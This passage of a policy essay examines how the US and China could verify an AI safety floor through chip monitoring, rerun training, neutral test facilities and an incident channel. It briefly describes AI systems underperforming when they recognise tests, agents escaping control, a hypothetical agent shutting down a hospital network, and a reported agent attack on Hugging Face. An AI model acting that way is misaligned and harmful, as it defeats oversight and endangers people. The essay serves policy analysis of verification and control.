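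The weak point in these calculations is the assumption that the chips keep accurate records. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component that Intel had put through a demanding certification. A government has far greater resources and can examine its own chips for as long as it likes. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access can defeat the protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage.

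Each country would also have to trust chips designed by the other's companies. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied installing any. American officials would presumably be at least as reluctant to rely on records from Huawei's chips. Replacing existing chips with more trustworthy ones would be slow and expensive. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

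Separate devices attached to the chips avoid some of this problem, because both countries can examine a simple sensor more easily than an advanced processor. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detection software was trained only on permitted work, to flag anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of prohibited training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

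That result is impressive, but it comes from one chip and a very small model. The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would need to combine readings from many chips before anyone accused a foreign government of cheating. More seriously, the monitor can miss hidden training if the original recordings of permitted work are unreliable. Kimpson also describes two other experiments from 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98%, but their detection rate fell to 43% for one kind of disguised training.

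Another device would record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway, so far only a design, that would do this so that inspectors could later compare the traffic with the developer's declaration. The two sides would not have to trust the same processor, which would suit the United States and China.

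### Repeating the work

Even a complete record may be false, so inspectors can check it by repeating part of the training. The developer stores its training data, code and copies of the model from various stages. Inspectors pick a stretch of training at random, repeat it from the copy saved at the start, and check whether the result is close to the copy saved at the end. Repeating 1% of the 14.5-million-chip-day run would take 5,000 chips about a month.

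This could let inspectors verify promises that outsiders currently have to take on trust. Alibaba says it removed data on attack skills before training Qwen4-Max. If inspectors confirmed that a dataset had produced the model, they could search that dataset for the material Alibaba said it had left out.

The comparison can't be exact, because two runs on the same data give slightly different results. A clever forgery might fall within the margin of error, and researchers are still working on tests to detect such forgeries. Inspectors would also have to count the chips and account for their use to make sure the declared run was the only one.

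Repeating declared work would expose nearly everything a rival wants to steal, including the model, the data and the methods, so it would have to happen on computers that both sides guard. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects testing parts of such a system. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot that repeats declared work on a rack of H200 chips, with devices that monitor network traffic. Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team looks for weaknesses and publishes what it finds, including failures. The second project should be more informative, since Amodo sells engineering services in this field and has some incentive to make the technology look promising. Both projects are tiny compared with a frontier data centre.

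A neutral secure facility would let each country examine the other's models without acquiring them. In the scheme Harack and colleagues describe, the two governments would jointly build and guard a data centre. The developer would bring its model in encrypted form, the verifier would bring its tests, and only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building. The tests also have to stay secret, because a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that had seen the questions could train its model to pass.

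The facility is the best answer to skipped tests because inspectors could run their own. They would no longer need to know whether the developer ran one, which is almost impossible to establish from outside. They would still need to confirm that they had been given the model the company is using, since a developer could submit a weaker one and keep the dangerous one for itself. The methods above could help with that. A model might also recognise the test and underperform.

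The facility doesn't exist, but developers have tried the basic idea. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which they inspected a program together and then ran it on data they didn't show each other. It relied on confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that keeps data hidden even from the owner of the computer. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. But verification between the United States and China would have to withstand attacks by a great power, and Harack warns that the technology's designers didn't build it for that.

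Cryptographic proofs come last because they are the most deeply built into a developer's work, although they expose the least. The simplest kind is a commitment. When a developer finishes a model, it computes a short code from the weights and gives the code to the verifier. Months later, the developer brings a model to the neutral facility, which computes the code again. If the two codes match, the verifier knows it is the same model and has learned nothing else about it.

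Developers could start doing this now, and it would prevent them from swapping models or rewriting test reports after an accident. But the code shows only that a file hasn't changed, so a company could still commit to test results it had invented. Stronger proofs can show that somebody performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but Shavit found in 2023 that they were far too slow for cutting-edge training.

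### Chinese work on verification

The detailed proposals above come from Western institutions, but leading Chinese scientists have supported the general idea. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in calling for research into verification in a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice. Chinese engineers are also working on some of the necessary technology. Baker and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Dhar and colleagues, list Huawei among the chip designers that have built or announced forms of confidential computing.

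None of this commits Beijing to admitting inspectors. Yao and Xue can recommend research, but the government would have to open the data centres. Huawei may want confidential computing simply because its customers do.

Joint experiments would be a sensible way to start, and Amodo points to a precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists went to each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each to see whether their instruments agreed. The AI equivalent could use an old model and a few dozen chips, so neither side would risk much. Chinese and American engineers could try to break each other's devices before anyone relied on them.

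### Two arms-control treaties

Inspections worked under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the destruction, and made visits at short notice. They were also permanently stationed outside one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still legally made a longer-range missile, part of which looked much like part of a banned one, so American inspectors checked the missiles as they left and had a large X-ray machine to see inside the canisters.

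Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with widening the range of politically possible agreements towards the end of the Cold War. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile after the inspections ended, and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the accusation.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

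The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but didn't learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Attempts to add inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats.

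The two treaties suggest that inspections can make cooperation between rivals possible, and that a treaty without them may be worth very little. But the comparison with AI is limited. Under the INF Treaty, a single missile was proof of a violation. A safety floor allows companies to train powerful models but regulates how carefully they do it, so finding such a model wouldn't prove a violation. Models are also much quicker to copy than missiles, and while missile designs change over years, an inspector might find a different model on every visit to an AI company.

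Biology is closer in this respect, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same chips can train a careful company's model or a reckless one's. But a frontier training run is easier to verify than a secret weapons laboratory, because the laboratory can fit in an ordinary building while the training run still needs a huge number of specialised chips. Large-scale training is therefore more like missile production, while testing and internal use are more like biological research.

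Evidence would also have to arrive faster than it did for the Soviet programme, when the truth took well over a decade to come out. The lag between American and Chinese models is four to seven months, so evidence that arrived even a year late would be of little use to a developer that had already slowed down.

### What could be verified now, later or not at all

Some parts of a floor can be verified without new technology. Each country can read the other's published thresholds and see when a model comes out. It can probably find a new data centre big enough for a frontier training run, though less reliably if the builders try to hide it. If both governments agreed, inspectors could begin counting chips, and developers could hand over cryptographic commitments to their models and test reports.

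Limits on the size of training runs, orders to stop training, and tests of unreleased models in a neutral facility would take longer to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly let them do far more with the same computing power. These assumptions make the estimate more credible, although nobody has built the full system they describe.

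Their five years begin when governments make that serious effort, and funding has been small so far. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one leading type of verification device, which is less than the price of 140 H100 chips. They expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

Rivals may never be able to fully verify each other's compliance with the rules on securing weights and monitoring internal use. A Chinese inspector checking how well OpenAI guards its weights would need to learn where the defences are weak, and OpenAI would be foolish to allow that. An American inspector would meet the same objection at DeepSeek. A neutral auditor might examine written procedures, but would struggle to confirm that staff followed them every day. Sensors could eventually detect a huge undeclared deployment inside a company, but they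 would be much less likely to detect an unmonitored agent running on a few dozen chips, which may be enough for it to escape.

For these rules, each country would depend mainly on spies and whistleblowers. In the previous section's illustration, a 30% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating, but nobody knows whether insiders would make detection even that likely. Incident reports have the same weakness. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but if a Chinese or American model escapes and its developer recaptures it before it reaches anyone else's computers, the other country will probably never know.

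## Bringing China in by agreement or by outside pressure

Talks between Washington and Beijing have produced an AI dialogue, plans for a channel to report AI incidents, and statements that people should stay in control of weapons, but the talks have not yet placed any duties on AI developers. Foreign laws, chip controls and threats of sanctions have put Chinese companies under pressure, but there is little sign that the pressure has made them more careful.

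### What the talks have produced

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI risks, but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry, so the two sides have disagreed about outside pressure since the talks began.

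In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* traces this agreement to the Geneva talks, and reports that the two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risks until 2026. The agreement was probably easy to reach, since neither country seemed to want to give that decision to a machine.

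Donald Trump and Xi restarted the talks in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to set up an AI dialogue. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected it to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about 18. The first session was part of trade negotiations held from 20 to 23 September.

The two governments have described these meetings differently:

| Meeting | What both governments reported | What only one reported |
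|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI risks | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing important |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plans for an AI dialogue | United States: the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state groups |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, an incident channel and another exchange in November | United States: both sides would call AI "super intelligence" |
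| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A general wish to keep AI under human control | United States: no major military operation without a person involved |

The September agreement is the most useful for a safety floor because the incident channel could eventually carry the reports that a floor requires. China's commerce ministry names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the dialogue in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), its account of the talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced much the same arrangements but did not make clear which incidents would count.

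He Lifeng and Bessent have the authority to make a deal, but they run economic policy and neither leads a body that tests AI models. The main American testing body, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department. Bessent has publicly criticised that department over chip exports, although he now plays down the disagreement. In China, the CAC can stop a public release, while much of the testing expertise is at Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A useful dialogue would need to include people from all these bodies.

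The dialogue also depends on trade relations, because it is part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The same officials negotiated the tariff truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could collapse too, even if neither government has any complaint about them.

### The November talks

Bessent came closer to the subject of a safety floor on 10 November, in a speech in New York. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help them agree on what makes a good test. But American officials could explain how they test for hacking skills, and Chinese officials could explain filing, without either country changing what it does.

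When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main announcement was about military AI. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in major military decisions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

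The military agreement, if there is one, is vague. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole, and reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a precise military agreement would not apply to a company that releases a dangerous model to the public.

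The AI dialogue was supposed to meet again on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or what it achieved. Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade* reports that a working group on farm trade, set up in the same September negotiations, met on 23 and 24 November, and that the Chinese commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day.

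In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the US-China AI dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. So far, the two governments have discussed what to tell each other after something goes wrong.

### What an incident channel needs

The channel's most obvious use is to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and shuts down a hospital network in Chengdu, and Chinese investigators trace the shutdown to American servers. Washington could quickly send a message identifying the agent, explaining how to block it, and saying that the company is shutting it down.

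Before Washington can send that message, the company has to tell the government about the incident. In a VOA interview about the channel, Paul Triolo said each country would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. China's cybersecurity rules already require some reports within about four hours. California's frontier AI law generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the reports go to state officials. If the hospital's patients were not in obvious danger, Beijing might have identified the American company long before Washington heard from it.

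A reporting duty also doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. An incident channel therefore depends on another part of a safety floor, which is monitoring internal use.

The governments also need a common threshold for reporting. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The Chengdu attack would meet both tests, but an agent that broke into a Chinese company's systems without damaging anything would meet only Triolo's.

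A low reporting threshold is better for a safety floor because a high one would leave out early warnings. An agent that escapes without causing harm may reveal the same weakness as one that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce many reports about minor break-ins, and officials might stop reading them carefully. To prevent this, they could send the minor cases in a monthly summary and reserve urgent messages for attacks in progress.

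Both countries also need named technical staff who can answer at any hour. An official who knows only trade policy couldn't judge whether an agent might have copied itself elsewhere. Triolo suggests using existing AI safety institutions or new regulators for this role. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants both leaders to hear quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, so the technical staff would need a direct route to the leaders.

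Finally, the channel has to protect secrets. A full report on an escaped agent might reveal how it broke into a network or how a company trains its models. Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the governments handle such information. An initial message could probably leave most of it out, because the other country mainly needs to know what the agent is doing and how to stop it.

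Even a prompt report might not be believed, because a government that had deliberately attacked the hospital could also blame an escaped agent. The recipient would want evidence such as the agent's records, which the sender would be reluctant to hand over. The channel can make misunderstandings less likely, but it does not verify the reports sent through it.

Chinese state media have treated the missing details as the main task for the next talks. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV and reprinted by Wallstreetcn, calls for agreement on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens when a country fails to report. The last point goes further than anything the governments have announced.

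### Risk levels instead of red lines

The same commentary calls for the governments to agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control. Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has similarly proposed shared risk levels instead of fixed red lines.

Suppose the red line is that no model may copy itself onto another computer. If a Chinese model does this in a closed test, its developer has crossed the line even though nobody was in danger, and Chinese officials might deny that it happened. With risk levels instead of a red line, they could share what they learned without admitting to a violation. They could report the test as a level-two event and reserve level five for a model that is spreading across the internet.

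Levels on a shared scale are easier to agree on than red lines, but like the grades in China's own Governance Framework, they don't by themselves require a developer to stop. A shared scale would support a safety floor only if developers had to withhold models that reached the highest levels. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University still considers mutually acceptable red lines essential for AI in nuclear command systems. A shared scale could include a red line as its top level.

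Somebody also has to assign the levels. The agencies with the authority to stop a release often lack the expertise to evaluate a model, so they would have to rely on outside testers or on the developer. A developer grading its own model has a good reason to choose a low level. The two countries could begin by having CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory grade the same open model separately and compare their results. This wouldn't require sharing confidential information, and a large disagreement would show that the scale wasn't ready.

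Other Chinese scholars also favour narrow cooperation, according to AI Safety in China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests joint exercises and technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include red-teaming and model evaluation methods in any cooperation, but says China won't accept frameworks that the United States defines alone. China would therefore be more likely to accept an American proposal for a floor if Chinese testers had helped write it.

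### Foreign laws that reach Chinese developers

The European Union can regulate a Chinese model sold in Europe without Beijing's agreement. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Making the weights available for download counts as placing it on the market. These companies must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with closed models must also prepare technical documentation.

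The duties that matter for a safety floor apply to models with "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the authorities, even if the weights are open. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold that it considers equally capable.

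A common estimate of the calculations used in training is six times the number of active parameters (the ones a model uses for each word) times the number of words or word fragments in its training data. The developers' published figures for three models from 2024 and 2025 give these results:

| Model | Active parameters | Word fragments in training | Estimated calculations | Share of EU threshold |
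|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48% |

All three fall below the threshold, although newer models may not. If Moonshot doubled both the active parameters and the training data of K2, the training compute would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the stricter duties would apply.

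The same model would still be far below the American computing thresholds. California's law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses similar thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so whether the strictest duties apply to it depends on how much computing it uses. DeepSeek and Moonshot could avoid those duties by falling below either the computing or the revenue threshold.

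These compute thresholds favour developers that get more capability from the same amount of compute, including those that learn from other companies' models. A Chinese model could be nearly as dangerous as an American one while its developer has no obligations under California law. A threshold based on tested capabilities would be fairer to American companies and better for safety, but someone would have to run the tests.

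The EU can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge the law by its fines. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models agree to set out which risks they will accept and not to proceed when the risks are too high. No Chinese company was on the list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025, but companies that don't sign must still obey the law.

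European regulators have dealt with DeepSeek under other laws. When Italy's data-protection authority questioned the company in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek later cooperated with Italy's competition authority and promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make mistakes. A foreign regulator can therefore get a Chinese developer to make a small change, but withholding a model would be a much larger concession than adding a warning.

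Chinese companies can also avoid Europe. Tencent has released several Hunyuan models under a licence that doesn't apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. This may keep Tencent outside the European rules, but anyone willing to ignore the licence can still download the weights. Europe can set conditions for access to its market, but it can't stop a developer from training a dangerous model in Shenzhen and releasing it everywhere else.

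### Chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy, and it requires a licence. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, which they had been renting in data centres abroad, and adds scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Bessent was leading the AI talks at the same time.

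The latest US export controls have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models (Gulf News, *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). This may lengthen the American lead.

But Chinese companies are finding replacements for American chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s and is probably many years behind in chipmaking. If he is right about chipmaking, the controls will give Washington leverage for some time, but it will lose that leverage if Chinese chips improve faster than he expects.

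Smuggling also weakens the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre operator suspected of diverting restricted chips to China.

Washington also needs help from its allies. The Dutch company ASML makes some of the most important chipmaking equipment. According to El Balad, an Egyptian news site, the Dutch foreign minister has opposed an American bill to tighten controls on exports of such equipment to China. He insists that the Netherlands sets its own export controls.

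These controls apply however carefully a Chinese developer behaves, so Alibaba would face the same restrictions even if it published an excellent safety framework.

### Accusations of copying

American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies allegedly used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Distillation has legitimate uses, such as making a smaller version of a model that a customer is allowed to copy. Anthropic's complaint is that these companies broke its terms and disguised what they were doing.

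Copying shortens the American lead and may also transfer dangerous skills without their safeguards. If an American company spends months making its model refuse requests for help with weapons, a company that collects that model's answers about programming and science may get much of its ability without the refusals.

American officials have threatened sanctions over the copying. Z.ai's experience suggests that sanctions alone won't make a company adopt safety rules. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025 over alleged links to China's military modernisation. The following month, Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, and it still had none in 2026. The listing wasn't meant as a safety measure, and it gave Z.ai no reason to publish a framework, because publishing one wouldn't have got the company off the list.

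### Whether pressure makes Beijing bargain

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks only maximum pressure will make Beijing bargain in good faith. According to VOA, he told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. On this view, chip controls could help by convincing Beijing that it won't catch up. McGuire says the dialogue could still build confidence and help both governments understand the risks, but he thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can produce for now.

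In meetings with Graylin and colleagues, Chinese contacts blamed the controls for a shortage of safety testing. Some American analysts think the controls also destroy the trust that an agreement needs. Cai makes the related argument that both countries may become less secure if each seeks security through technological advantage.

The claim about testing is only partly convincing, because the controls make tests harder for Chinese companies but not impossible. The test in the earlier example needs 1,000 chips for two weeks. A company with 200,000 chips would give up 0.5% of its computing power during that time, while a company with 10,000 would give up 10%, perhaps when customers were waiting to use it.

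The claim about trust also needs qualification, because pressure evidently hasn't made dialogue impossible. Trump and Xi met three days after the November chip rule, and Beijing still appears to have agreed to a date for the next AI talks. But talking is much easier than promising to withhold a valuable model. A Chinese official who proposed that promise would have to explain why China should concede even more to a country that already restricts its access to chips. Chinese distrust may therefore matter more when the talks turn to companies' duties.

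The record doesn't support McGuire very well either. Washington kept its chip controls throughout the two years when there were no formal AI talks. The incident channel came out of negotiations that also lowered tariffs and extended a trade truce, so Beijing may have agreed to it because relations were improving. McGuire could fairly reply that Washington has never applied maximum pressure, since it still licenses the H200 and smugglers supply better chips, but that also means his theory hasn't been tested.

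The larger problem with the current pressure is that it doesn't reward compliance. In the earlier two-country example, a guaranteed penalty of 10 for cheating would turn a lone cheat's gain of 3 into a loss of 7. But if the country suffers the penalty whatever it does, it gets −7 by cheating and −10 by keeping the floor, so cheating is still the better choice. Chip controls may give American developers more time, but they apply whether or not Chinese developers keep the floor, so they don't give Chinese developers a reason to use their own time carefully.

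Washington could make some of the pressure conditional. For example, it could let a Chinese developer rent advanced chips in a neutral data centre if it used them only for safety tests and shared the results. Tests need far less computing than training, so a developer that secretly used the chips for training would gain little. The offer would also show whether a lack of chips really is an obstacle to safety testing. If Z.ai or Moonshot refused it, the argument that American controls are holding back safety work would be much harder to believe.

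A larger bargain would have to offer China more, such as licences to buy better chips, in return for independent tests and a duty to withhold dangerous models. Washington would resist, because the export controls also protect its lead, which Bessent calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing would worry that a later US president might cancel the licences after Chinese companies had slowed down. Chan considers a grand bargain very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

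The incident channel is a more realistic place to start, since both governments have already agreed to it and neither has to give up its lead. They could publish a definition of a reportable incident and name the offices that will respond, without settling the dispute over chips. If they can't do that, there is little reason to expect them to agree on when a company must withhold its best model.
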